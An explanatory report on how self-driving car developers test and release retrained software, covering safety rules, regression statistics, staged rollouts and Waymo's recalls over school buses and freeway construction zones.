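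Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* goes too far in promising that a car using RSS with any driving policy "will never cause an accident". A safety rule can act only on what the perception system reports. In the rebuilt school bus scene, the old release drove on in 18% of runs. Suppose a perfect stop-arm rule is added but receives faulty input in 5% of runs. The car would then drive on in 0.9% of runs if those faults are unrelated to the network's own failures, but in 5% if the same missed detection causes both.

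False detections also matter because they can make a car brake needlessly. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) treats missed objects as the main safety concern and needless braking as mostly a matter of comfort, as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. One of the motorcycle crashes involving Zoox's test cars showed that other drivers don't always do so.

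The flood recall looks like a better case for a rule, because perception had at least partly worked. The software could detect a "potentially untraversable flooded lane" and still only slow down, according to recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). A rule could make the car stop when the software detects such a lane. But these lanes are only "potentially" untraversable, and a rule that applied to every doubtful patch of water would also stop cars at puddles.

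Rules can also conflict. Mobileye explains that if an object suddenly appears in front of the car, RSS requires the car to swerve across a lane line when that avoids a crash without causing another, so a rule against crossing lane lines needs an exception. A conflict of this kind contributed to Waymo's school bus failures. The number of pairs of rules that might conflict grows from 45 with 10 rules to 1,225 with 50.

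The RSS rule for following other cars avoids this problem by design. It sets an upper limit on the robotaxi's acceleration for each nearby car, and the robotaxi obeys the lowest limit, which satisfies all of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this would fail if another rule required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, because the car might have to brake and accelerate at once. Rules that only require more caution are therefore easier to combine, but a car that obeys many of them may hardly move.

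### Rules or more training

Developers of hybrid systems argue that training alone leaves too many failures. Mobileye warns that a network trained on human driving will learn common bad habits, such as rolling through stop signs, and see too few examples of rare but correct behaviour. Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its "safety bar at the scale that we operate". Axios gives no figures for this, and Mobileye and Waymo both have a commercial interest in the comparison. Sural and Rajkumar's results offer some independent support, since a simple map check would have caught many of a strong planner's failures.

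Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, argue that a system should eliminate unreasonable risks as well as match human failure rates on average. A fleet could have fewer crashes than human drivers and still drive past children getting off a bus. A developer can use a rule to target that behaviour directly.

Tesla argues for training on the grounds that good driving involves too many judgements to write down, as in Elluswamy's example of the puddle. Waymo partly agrees. It abandoned its many specialised modules because they became impossible to maintain, and it prefers to learn what matters from data rather than rely on what it calls "brittle human priors". It uses its validation layer in addition to training. When the Critic flags bad driving, Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the driver on them and tests the result in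 simulation.

That combination makes sense for the school bus. The law is clear, the stop arm is usually visible, and a mistake could kill a child, so a veto is worth some needless stops. A veto would work poorly for merging into heavy traffic, because whether a gap is acceptable depends on how several drivers respond. Even near a school bus, a car that relies on the veto may approach too fast and brake late, while a well-trained network would slow down early.

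A veto can also hide a fault that is getting worse. If retraining makes the network propose to pass the bus in 30% of runs instead of 18%, the car may still stop every time until the perception system misses a stop arm. The developer therefore needs to count rejected paths as well as failures on the road, and can use the rejected paths as new training examples.

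## Testing a new release against the old one

Before installing a retrained release in every car, the developer reruns the failed scene, runs a large set of older scenarios and compares the overall results with those of the old release. It then tests the new release on the road with safety staff aboard. Next, it installs the release in part of the fleet, monitors those cars closely and keeps the ability to restore the old software.

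*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. Eight described a similar progression from simulation to real hardware and vehicles, though teams often return to an earlier stage when the software changes. The researchers recruited seven of the nine through their own contacts, so the companies may not be typical.

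### Rerunning the failed scene

In the rebuilt school bus scene, the old release drove on in 18% of runs. Suppose the new release waits in all 50 of its runs. Its true failure rate could still be several per cent, and a calculation called the rule of three gives an upper limit. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

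n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

p ≈ 3/n

Fifty runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 6%. It takes 300 clean runs to lower that limit to 1%, and 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. One failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

The runs should include streets, bus models and lighting that the developer did not use in training. They should also include scenes in which the car should drive on, because a car that never moves would pass every test that only requires it to wait.

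Like the 18%, the limit holds only for the chosen mix of scenes, and only as far as the simulator is realistic. If the stop arm is in plain view in all 300 runs, they don't show how the car responds to an arm half hidden by a van, or how it handles the rest of its driving.

### Running the regression suite

Developers keep a regression suite, a set of scenarios that every new release must run. The people Song and colleagues interviewed take scenarios from regulations, expert knowledge and recorded drives, and also generate them by computer. Failures on the road are another source.

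The suite therefore keeps growing and takes longer to run. If two releases each run 10,000 scenarios of 20 seconds ten times, the comparison takes 46 days of simulated driving. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics* (2026) describes ways to reduce testing time, such as removing redundant tests, selecting a subset, or running the most varied, quickest or most collision-prone scenarios first. In ordinary software, a developer can often skip tests of code that hasn't changed. This is risky after retraining, because a change to shared weights can affect any behaviour. Changing the order of the tests is safer, as long as the developer completes the suite before release.

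Some tests are also flaky, meaning the same software passes them on one run and fails them on another. A simulator should give the same result whenever it starts from the same random seed, but several common ones don't. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and processes running at the same time among the causes. Osikowicz and colleagues found that about a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). An earlier study, *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), found only 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of failure. Results can also differ between simulators, as *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*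 (2025) points out.

The 2022 study discarded its flaky tests, which makes sense for building a clean dataset. A release test that did the same might lose the scenes in which the car only just avoids a collision, because a tiny difference in timing can change the outcome. It is better to run such scenes many times on both releases and compare their failure rates.

A suite can also miss a failure that occurs during a test if its pass criteria are too loose. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls this false acceptance. For example, a test that checks only for collisions would pass a car that drives past an open bus door.

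### Comparing the two releases

Suppose the old release fails 300 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 260. Because both ran the same scenarios, the developer can see where they differ:

| | New release passes | New release fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old release passes | 9,650 | 50 |
| Old release fails | 90 | 210 |

McNemar's test compares the 90 repaired cases with the 50 newly broken ones and ignores the 9,860 where the releases agree. If the two releases were equally good, about 70 of the 140 differences should favour each. The test statistic is

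χ² = (90 − 50)² / (90 + 50) = 1,600/140 ≈ 11.4

If the two releases were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and one of 11.4 or more would occur less than once in 1,000. This is strong evidence that the new release fails less often on scenarios like these. The 95% interval for the improvement is about 17 to 63 fewer failures per 10,000.

Using the same scenarios for both releases makes the comparison much more sensitive. If the results of 300 and 260 had come from two unrelated sets of 10,000 scenarios, the corresponding statistic would have been about 2.9, and the developer couldn't have ruled out chance.

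But McNemar's test only counts cases. The statistic would be 11.4 whether the 50 negative flips were needless stops or collisions with pedestrians.

### Severity weights and separate limits

One remedy is to add up failures by severity, a common type of risk measure according to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. Suppose the 140 differences fall into three categories (the counts and weights are invented):

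| Failure | Weight | Repaired | Newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless stop or long hesitation | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| Minor violation or low-speed scrape | 10 | 28 | 6 |
| Endangering someone on foot | 100 | 2 | 4 |

The repaired cases total 540 points (60 + 280 + 200) and the newly broken ones total 500 (40 + 60 + 400), so the new release still looks better by 40 points. If the weight for endangering a pedestrian is 200 instead of 100, it looks worse by 160 points. The two releases tie at a weight of 120, and no experiment can establish whether endangering a person is 100 or 200 times as bad as a needless stop.

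A developer can avoid relying on that choice by setting separate limits for critical categories. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) similarly distinguishes "global" criteria for acceptable risk from criteria for particular scenarios. Here, the limit might be no confirmed new cases of endangering a pedestrian. If the two repaired cases involve school buses and the four new ones involve pedestrian crossings, the new release breaks that limit whatever the weights.

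Engineers can't use McNemar's test to enforce such a limit because the numbers are too small. For two repairs and four new failures, the exact version of the test gives a p-value of 0.69, which is no evidence of a difference. Even five new failures and no repairs would not be significant at the 5% level. Engineers therefore have to examine each critical case and rerun it with both releases. If the new release fails at one crossing in 30 of 50 runs and the old one in none, the regression is real, however good the overall result is.

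### How the comparison can mislead

Random outcomes inflate the counts of both repaired cases and negative flips. Reruns can separate chance differences from real ones, but the developer has to rerun both groups. Rerunning only the negative flips, and discounting those that pass the second time, would favour the new release.

Scenarios from the same drive are also not independent, since they share streets, weather and often surrounding cars. Suppose the 10,000 scenarios come from 1,000 drives, ten from each, and the differences between releases have a correlation of 0.3 within a drive. The variance is then 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, and the McNemar statistic falls from 11.4 to about 3.1, which is no longer significant. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, allow for this by resampling whole driving logs when they calculate their intervals. The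 rule of three also assumes independent runs, so 300 slight variations on 30 scenes count as fewer than 300 runs.

The more tests a developer runs, the more likely it is that at least one will give a misleading result by chance. A release with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If a developer tests ten such releases, the chance that at least one completes its 300 runs without a failure is 40%. A developer who checks 20 independent categories for changes at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if nothing has changed.

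Zhu and colleagues use Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that isn't small enough. This is sensible for claims of improvement but may be too strict for detecting regressions, because a false alarm requires only some reruns, while a missed regression gets released to vehicles on the road.

Developers can also tune a release to the suite without training on its scenarios, by choosing changes that raise the score. Zhu and colleagues compared seven driving planners on NAVSIM before and after optimisation, which in most cases targeted the benchmark's score or something close to it. The score rose for all seven, though one gain was too small to be reliable. Lane keeping, which the score left out, got worse for six planners and improved only for NoRD. ReCogDrive 2B's score, for example, rose from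 0.863 to 0.905 while its lane keeping fell from 0.860 to 0.802.

They also built 42 pairs of nearly identical plans in which one plan drove on the wrong side, covering 8.8 metres against the traffic direction on average. The average difference in score was about 0.00002. Scenarios the developers have never used wouldn't reveal this fault if scored the same way, so a release test also needs measures that nobody has optimised for.

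Finally, a suite usually contains far more difficult scenes than ordinary driving does. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that covering every type of scenario doesn't reveal the remaining risk. To estimate that risk, the developer must weight each type by how often it occurs:

θ = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q_k p_k

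Here θ is the chance of failure in a randomly chosen scenario on the road, q is each scenario type's share of real driving, and p is that type's failure rate. Suppose half of the 10,000 scenarios are difficult ones that make up 1% of real driving, and the other half are ordinary. If all 90 repairs were in the difficult half and all 50 new failures in the ordinary half, the failure rate would fall by 1.8 percentage points in difficult scenarios and rise by 1 point in ordinary ones. The overall failure rate on the road would rise by 0.97 points, even though the new release had 40 fewer failures on the suite.

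Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", meaning that each caused a failure once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Repairing many of these would hardly improve reliability. But a rare fault in a car can still kill someone, so frequency should be used alongside the severity limits and not replace them.

### Driving with safety staff

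A release that passes in simulation may behave differently in a car. One of Song and colleagues' interviewees said models can change their behaviour when engineers convert and compress them for the vehicle's computer. The developer should therefore repeat the test suite on the final version, using the car's own hardware where possible. A company that distils a large model into a small one should test the small one.

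Test tracks add real sensors, brakes and delays under controlled conditions. Tests on public roads also involve other people, whose behaviour a simulator may not reproduce. A safety driver can still take over at this stage.

The main weakness of these drives is the small number of miles. If 20 test cars each drive 100 miles a day for two weeks, they cover 28,000 miles, and a mistake that occurs once in 50,000 miles has a 57% chance of never appearing. Even if it does appear, engineers may be unable to reproduce it. One interviewee described critical failures that occurred only occasionally and required testers, system owners and suppliers to investigate. None of the nine interviewees had a general solution.

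They also had no standard for how much testing is enough. One described releasing in stages with mileage targets, while another found it hard to say how many miles would show that a system was mature. Teams sometimes accepted known limitations because they were short of time and equipment.

### Releasing to part of the fleet

In a staged deployment, the developer installs the new release in a small share of the cars and leaves the old one in the rest. Suppose 200 of 4,000 cars receive the new release and each drives 150 miles a day. Together they cover 30,000 miles a day, so a mistake that occurs once in 50,000 miles has a 45% chance of appearing on the first day and a 95% chance within five days. If all 4,000 cars had the release, the same mistake would occur about 12 times a day.

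The developer can compare cars running the new release with cars still running the old one, as long as both groups drive in the same places at the same hours. If the new release starts in an easy suburb, it may look safer than it is. The developer can also check whether the new release performs as expected from its tests. Waymo described this kind of monitoring in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

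Even a careful staged deployment can miss a failure. If a release goes out in July, the cars running it encounter few school buses, so a summer without problems is little evidence of how they will handle those buses in September. Monitoring also misses any failure it can't recognise. Serious crashes are so rare that 200 cars may drive for months without one, even if the new release has made them more likely.

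A rollback returns the cars to the old release. The developer should decide in advance what would trigger one, such as a single confirmed case of passing a stopped school bus or a clear rise in hard braking. Otherwise, people who have worked on a release for months may be tempted to explain away the first bad events. The old software also has to keep working with the current maps and remote assistance tools.

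Rolling back to the old release also brings back the old failure, so the cars would have to avoid school buses again. When the new failure occurs only in certain places, a driving restriction may be better. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of temporarily deactivating the system on particular stretches of road.

### Waymo's approval guidelines

The most detailed public account of how a company approves a release comes from Waymo's own staff. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out twelve criteria, which cover the organisation's safety processes as well as the car's driving. Several bear directly on a repair:

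- For predicted collisions, Waymo compares the release with a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads, and looks for regressions against its own earlier releases.
- For traffic law, it turns road rules into testable requirements, with minimum scores for groups of scenarios and target rates for the most important behaviours.
- For impeded progress, it sets target rates for improper stops, slowing and stranded cars, which could expose a release that has become too cautious.
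- For field safety, it monitors cars in service and can suspend all or part of the service.

Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to adjust a target to fit a disappointing result. The specialist responsible for each method then writes a report on the release. A committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and a safety board makes the final decision.

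The board also decides how to deploy the release. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage and divide that mileage between cities. Capping the mileage limits how often a remaining fault can cause harm, although it doesn't make the car drive better.

No criterion automatically outranks the others, and Favarò and colleagues say that one failing indicator rarely settles the decision. They add that a single event can block a whole deployment or restrict an active one, and that both have happened, but they don't describe the events.

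Waymo draws some of its evidence for a new release from miles driven by earlier ones, if it considers their behaviour still relevant. This saves a great deal of testing, but relevance is hard to judge after retraining. Many estimates from mileage assume a constant failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues warn that software updates can make that assumption false.

The guidelines contain no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure, and Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a system is ready. Outsiders can therefore see what Waymo examines but not how strict it is. The traffic-law criterion seems to cover stopping for school buses, yet a few months after the guidelines came out, Waymo's cars were failing to stop for them. This suggests that Waymo's tests missed the software conflict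 behind the recall.

### What the technical standards require

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, as when a network mistakes a school bus for a parked coach. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* follows the standard in considering the remaining risk in both known and unknown scenarios. For a software change, the regression suite provides evidence about known scenarios, while road tests and monitoring can reveal unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, so retrained weights fall within its scope.

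In April 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/TS 5083, which gives guidance on design, testing and activities after deployment. It applies to systems that drive themselves in set conditions, whether or not a person must be ready to take over. By December 2025, ISO had listed a new edition as a project. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not sufficient for such systems, and that ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600 fill the gap.

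UL 4600 covers software updates most directly. It requires a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. According to UL, the argument must show an acceptable combination of analysis, simulation, closed-course testing and safe road testing for the first vehicle and again for each software update. The standard does not require a fixed number of road miles.

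A developer following UL 4600 couldn't rely on the old release's safety case alone for the school bus repair. To release the software, the developer would have to explain, for example, why 300 clean reruns are enough or why four new failures at pedestrian crossings are acceptable.

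## Recalls, and whether the fixes held

Waymo tested its fix for cars passing stopped school buses before installing it, but the cars were still passing them after the whole fleet had the new software. A few months after Waymo fixed how its cars handle freeway construction zones, the cars drove into closed lanes again. Waymo's reports to NHTSA give dates, counts and a short description of each fault, but much less detail about which part of the software went wrong or how the company changed it.

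A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice that its vehicles have a safety defect, and a plan to fix it. Waymo owns its robotaxis, so nobody has to take a car to a dealer, and the fix is often a software update. Waymo sometimes finishes installing the update before it files the recall, so the filing date doesn't reliably show when the cars were updated.

| Fault | Recall filed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
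| Moving off while a school bus still has its lights flashing or stop arm out | 10 December 2025 | software, complete by 17 November 2025 |
| Slowing but not stopping for floods on faster roads | by 6 May 2026 | driving restrictions from 20 April 2026, with a final remedy to follow |
| Driving into freeway construction zones | 17 June 2026 | software, complete by 29 June 2026 |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | 19 November 2026 | no freeway trips while Waymo develops a remedy |
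| Moving off after losing sight of an officer directing traffic | 19 November 2026 | software, complete by 6 November 2026 |

### Cars that stopped for a bus and then moved off

The fault behind the recall arose when a new method of predicting what other road users would do led the software to classify a car as blocking a school bus, and older features for keeping out of the way then made the car move off. In its recall report, published by NHTSA, Waymo says the older features had caused no failures of this kind before the driverless release of 20 August 2025, which introduced the new method and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Those features also cover other priority vehicles, such as public buses, so a car waiting for a school bus might also move off because the software classified it as blocking one of these other vehicles.

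A small calculation shows how a new prediction method could cause this without anyone touching the rule about school buses. Suppose the car moves off whenever

p × c > k

where p is the estimated probability that it is blocking the bus, c is the cost of blocking it and k is the cost of driving past. With c = 1 and k = 0.6, the car waits if p is 0.4 and leaves if p is 0.7. Raising k above 1 would make it wait whatever the prediction, because p can't be more than 1. (The formula and numbers are invented.)

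Waymo may have changed k, since it says the new software no longer puts moving out of the way ahead of waiting for the bus. It doesn't say where the ranking is set or whether it retrained anything. The ranking could be in hand-written code, in the weights of a scoring formula, or in what a trained network learned from its rewards. In the last case there may be no number to raise, and "prioritize" would only describe how the car behaves. The update also included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, so even if the violations had stopped, outsiders couldn't have attributed that to the new ranking alone.

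The best-known failure happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. As NHTSA describes it, a Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus and away down its left side, passing the crossing arm, a bar that swings out from the front of the bus, with children getting off nearby, and then the extended stop arm. NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already occurred, partly because Waymo was driving about two million miles a week.

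Waymo dates the first known case of the recalled fault to the same day, but it describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and then continued, and it found that case through its own monitoring. The two accounts could describe the same event or separate ones.

### Violations during the rollout and after it

On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out the repair as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. The company installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November.

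The Austin school district soon told Waymo that the repair wasn't working. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, lists 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the software updates. In one of them, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

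Those five are weaker evidence than they look, because Waymo sent its reassurance on the first day of a rollout that took twelve more days. The cars involved may still have had the old release. All 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault date from 14 November or earlier, before the rollout ended. In December, NHTSA asked Waymo which software version each car was running during each incident. The answer would show which violations happened after the repair.

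A violation on 1 December, reported by CBT News, is harder to explain away because every car had the update by then. According to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, Austin had documented 23 violations by the time the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January. That is four more than in the November letter. At the earlier rate, allowing three weeks for holidays, the district could have expected about nine more. If the rate hadn't changed, the chance of seeing four or fewer would be roughly 5%. So the repair probably helped in Austin, though it clearly didn't end the violations, and the number of Waymo trips there may also have changed.

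Other counts of these incidents measure different things. Waymo's 12 are citations that it attributes to one fault, while Austin's 19 and later 23 are violations from any cause. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. The new prediction method can't have caused any that happened before the August release, but a count that starts in May doesn't prove that any did.

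In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, asks whether Waymo's cars had been passing school buses all along or only began in autumn 2025. If the behaviour was old, Waymo either hadn't noticed it or hadn't acted. If it was new, it got through validation, and the miles driven with earlier software were a poor guide to the new release. Waymo's recall report supports the second explanation for the one fault it covers, but leaves open whether there were others.

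Koopman also counts two failed fixes by January 2026, but the recall report describes only one rollout. He roughly estimates that Waymo's record at school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Waymo claimed, after the November update, that its record was better than that of human drivers. Koopman's article doesn't show his calculation and BGR gives no figures for Waymo's claim, so neither can be checked from these articles.

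### Why Waymo kept driving near schools

In its letter, Austin demanded that Waymo stop running its cars from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

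Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The company announced the recall on 5 December and said it believed the November updates had "meaningfully improved" performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). The dates fit the idea that pressure from NHTSA hastened the decision but don't prove it, and Waymo calls the recall voluntary.

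Waymo didn't stop driving at those hours. Koopman says it refused the district's request, which the district repeated in January. He points out that Waymo had other options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or avoiding school buses by using the online apps that track them.

Cars that avoid school buses can't hurt anyone at a bus stop, but they provide no evidence that a repair works. A car with a safety driver still encounters buses, and the driver can brake if the repair fails. For a fault like this, which is rare but could kill a child, several weeks with safety drivers would have been a better test than normal service. Putting drivers in all 3,067 cars would have been expensive, but Waymo could have limited the test to school hours in the cities with known violations.

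### The wrong answer on East Oltorf Street

The best-documented violation after the repair seems to have had a different cause. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, flashed its red lights and extended two stop arms. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. According to the NTSB, three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

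While the Waymo car waited for remote assistance to reply, another car passed in the lane to its right. The agent then wrongly answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on, followed by a car behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people, and nobody crashed.

According to this preliminary account, the car stopped when others didn't, sent a sensible query to remote staff and received a wrong answer. Nothing in the account suggests that it moved off to get out of the way, so changing how the software ranks its priorities wouldn't necessarily have prevented the error. A better fix might be to train the remote staff, show them clearer images, or prevent one mistaken answer from overriding an extended stop arm. Nearly six weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance at school buses and how the car or the agent decides that the car may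 proceed.

Two days later a Waymo car passed another Austin bus, this time on a route for children with special needs. The NTSB, which can recommend changes but can't order them, is investigating these and the other Austin incidents. It has not yet determined a probable cause, and Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles, to review whether the December 2025 remedy was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency as identifying "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the repair. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents. A query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it isn't a finding that the repair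 failed.

The majority shows that violations continued after the repair, but not whether they became rarer, because the total number of incidents is confidential. For example, if NHTSA had counted 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the repair was complete and 30 in the 35 school weeks afterwards, 60% would have come after the repair even though the weekly number had fallen by about 60%. Growth in the fleet that year could also have raised the count, as could bus drivers and schools having more reason to look out for Waymo cars.

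Waymo has replied that it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March 2026", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging if it is right, but a citation requires someone to record the violation and issue a ticket. Waymo's first known case, in September 2025, didn't lead to one. Schools were also closed for much of the summer. The statement also suggests that citations continued until about March, four months after the repair.

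Violations could continue even through 20 school weeks without a citation. In January, Waymo's safety chief said its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week. If that means roughly 3,000 a week, the 20 weeks would cover 60,000 encounters. By the rule of three, the citation rate would be below 1 in 20,000 with 95% confidence. If only one violation in ten leads to a citation, the violation rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,000, or 30 violations over the 20 weeks.

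The same arithmetic helps to explain how a tested repair can leave violations on the road. At 3,000 encounters a week, a car that wrongly passes one bus in 1,500 would produce two violations a week across the fleet. In 300 test runs with that failure rate, there is an 82% chance of seeing no failure at all. (Tests that concentrate on difficult scenes would do better.)

Several explanations for the later incidents are possible:

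- The original conflict may survive in scenes that Waymo didn't test.
- Perception may miss a stop arm, in which case the new ranking never comes into play.
- A remote assistant may give a wrong answer, as in January.
- A later release may have brought the fault back or introduced another one.

Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* presents the query as a test of whether Waymo's update worked. The update may instead have done what Waymo designed it to do, and the remaining violations may have other causes. The danger to a child getting off the bus is the same either way, but each explanation would need a different repair. The public documents don't give enough detail to choose between them.

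### Thirteen entries into freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, and added Miami the following May. In the amended recall report that NHTSA published in July 2026, Waymo lists 13 entries into construction zones on three days:

| Date | Place | Cars | How they got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2026 | Phoenix | 1 | past a ramp closure sign |
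| 19 April 2026 | Phoenix | 5 | past ramp closure signs |
| 18 May 2026 | Bay Area | 7 | between cones marking a closed lane |

The total may be higher than thirteen, because Waymo also mentions "other events" without describing them. One passenger, Elliot Slade, said his car sped up in a construction zone while police were nearby. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces his post of 19 May, in which he wrote that the car had driven through cones and away from the police. It is unclear from the recall report whether his ride was one of the seven from the day before.

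Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. This looks like a correlated failure, in which many vehicles make the same mistake because they run the same software. If one Waymo car mishandles a closure, every other one that arrives before the company reacts may do the same. The 13 entries therefore provide less independent evidence than entries at 13 separate closures would.

After the Phoenix entries, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to help its cars identify closures. Less than a month later, the seven cars in the Bay Area drove onto closed roadway by another route. The April measures may have worked for planned closures with signs on the ramps but not for a line of cones on the freeway itself.

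Waymo gives two causes for the May entries, joined by "and/or": the software put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of the construction zone, or it didn't recognise the zone. The first is an error of priorities, as with the school bus. Changing those priorities won't help if the software doesn't recognise the zone. The filing doesn't separate the seven cars by cause.

Crash data would have missed all this. Federal data showed only four incidents involving Waymo cars on or near Phoenix freeways by the time of the recall, none of them in construction zones, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. Yet Waymo's own report lists six entries into construction zones in Phoenix. A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone can seriously endanger workers there and never appear in a crash database.

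### The remedy, and when freeway service resumed

Waymo filed the recall on 17 June, covering 3,871 cars. In the NHTSA copy of that first version, Waymo promises only "software improvements" and further operating measures, and says it will amend the filing once it has deployed a remedy. According to the July amendment, the new software recognises construction zones better, ranks them higher relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. It also responds better to emergency vehicles in those zones. Outside the software, Waymo improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistance more ways to help a car that has entered one.

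This combination makes sense when the cause is uncertain, because better recognition and better ranking deal with the two suspected faults, and slowing down reduces the danger if both fixes fail. But Waymo made all the changes together, so nobody outside the company can tell which of them mattered.

News reports and the recall documents seem to disagree about how long the cars were off the freeways. Most of the difference disappears when the events are put in order:

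| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 May | Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricts freeway driving |
| 16 June | Waymo begins installing the new software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume "freeway operations" |
| 29 June | the last driverless car receives the software |
| 29 July | freeway rides return for passengers in Phoenix |

SFist (2026) reported the pause on 22 May, a few days after the committee's decision. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) dates the return to 29 July, when Waymo's spokesperson used the phrase "welcoming riders on freeways again". Most likely, cars drove on freeways without paying passengers from 25 June and took them again from 29 July. No public account confirms this, but it fits the wording on both dates. Barmann's "six-week recall" matches the time from the filing to the return of passengers, but passengers had gone without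 freeway rides for about ten weeks.

Barmann expected service in the Bay Area to return within days of its return in Phoenix, and Waymo told reporters the same about Los Angeles. Austin got freeway rides in September. Passengers had to join a list to use the restored service, which let Waymo control how quickly it grew. But the list didn't keep the cars away from construction, which had caused the trouble. Gizmodo quotes the company as resuming operations "including areas with construction".

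### New entries and the California order

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state.

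The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the California DMV called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard" to the public because its vehicles had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment. The department pointed to the similar incidents of 18 May. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department also noted that the new incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action.

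To get the order lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV will then review the evidence. Waymo said the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other cities, but continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It kept running its service on ordinary streets, which provides over half a million trips a week.

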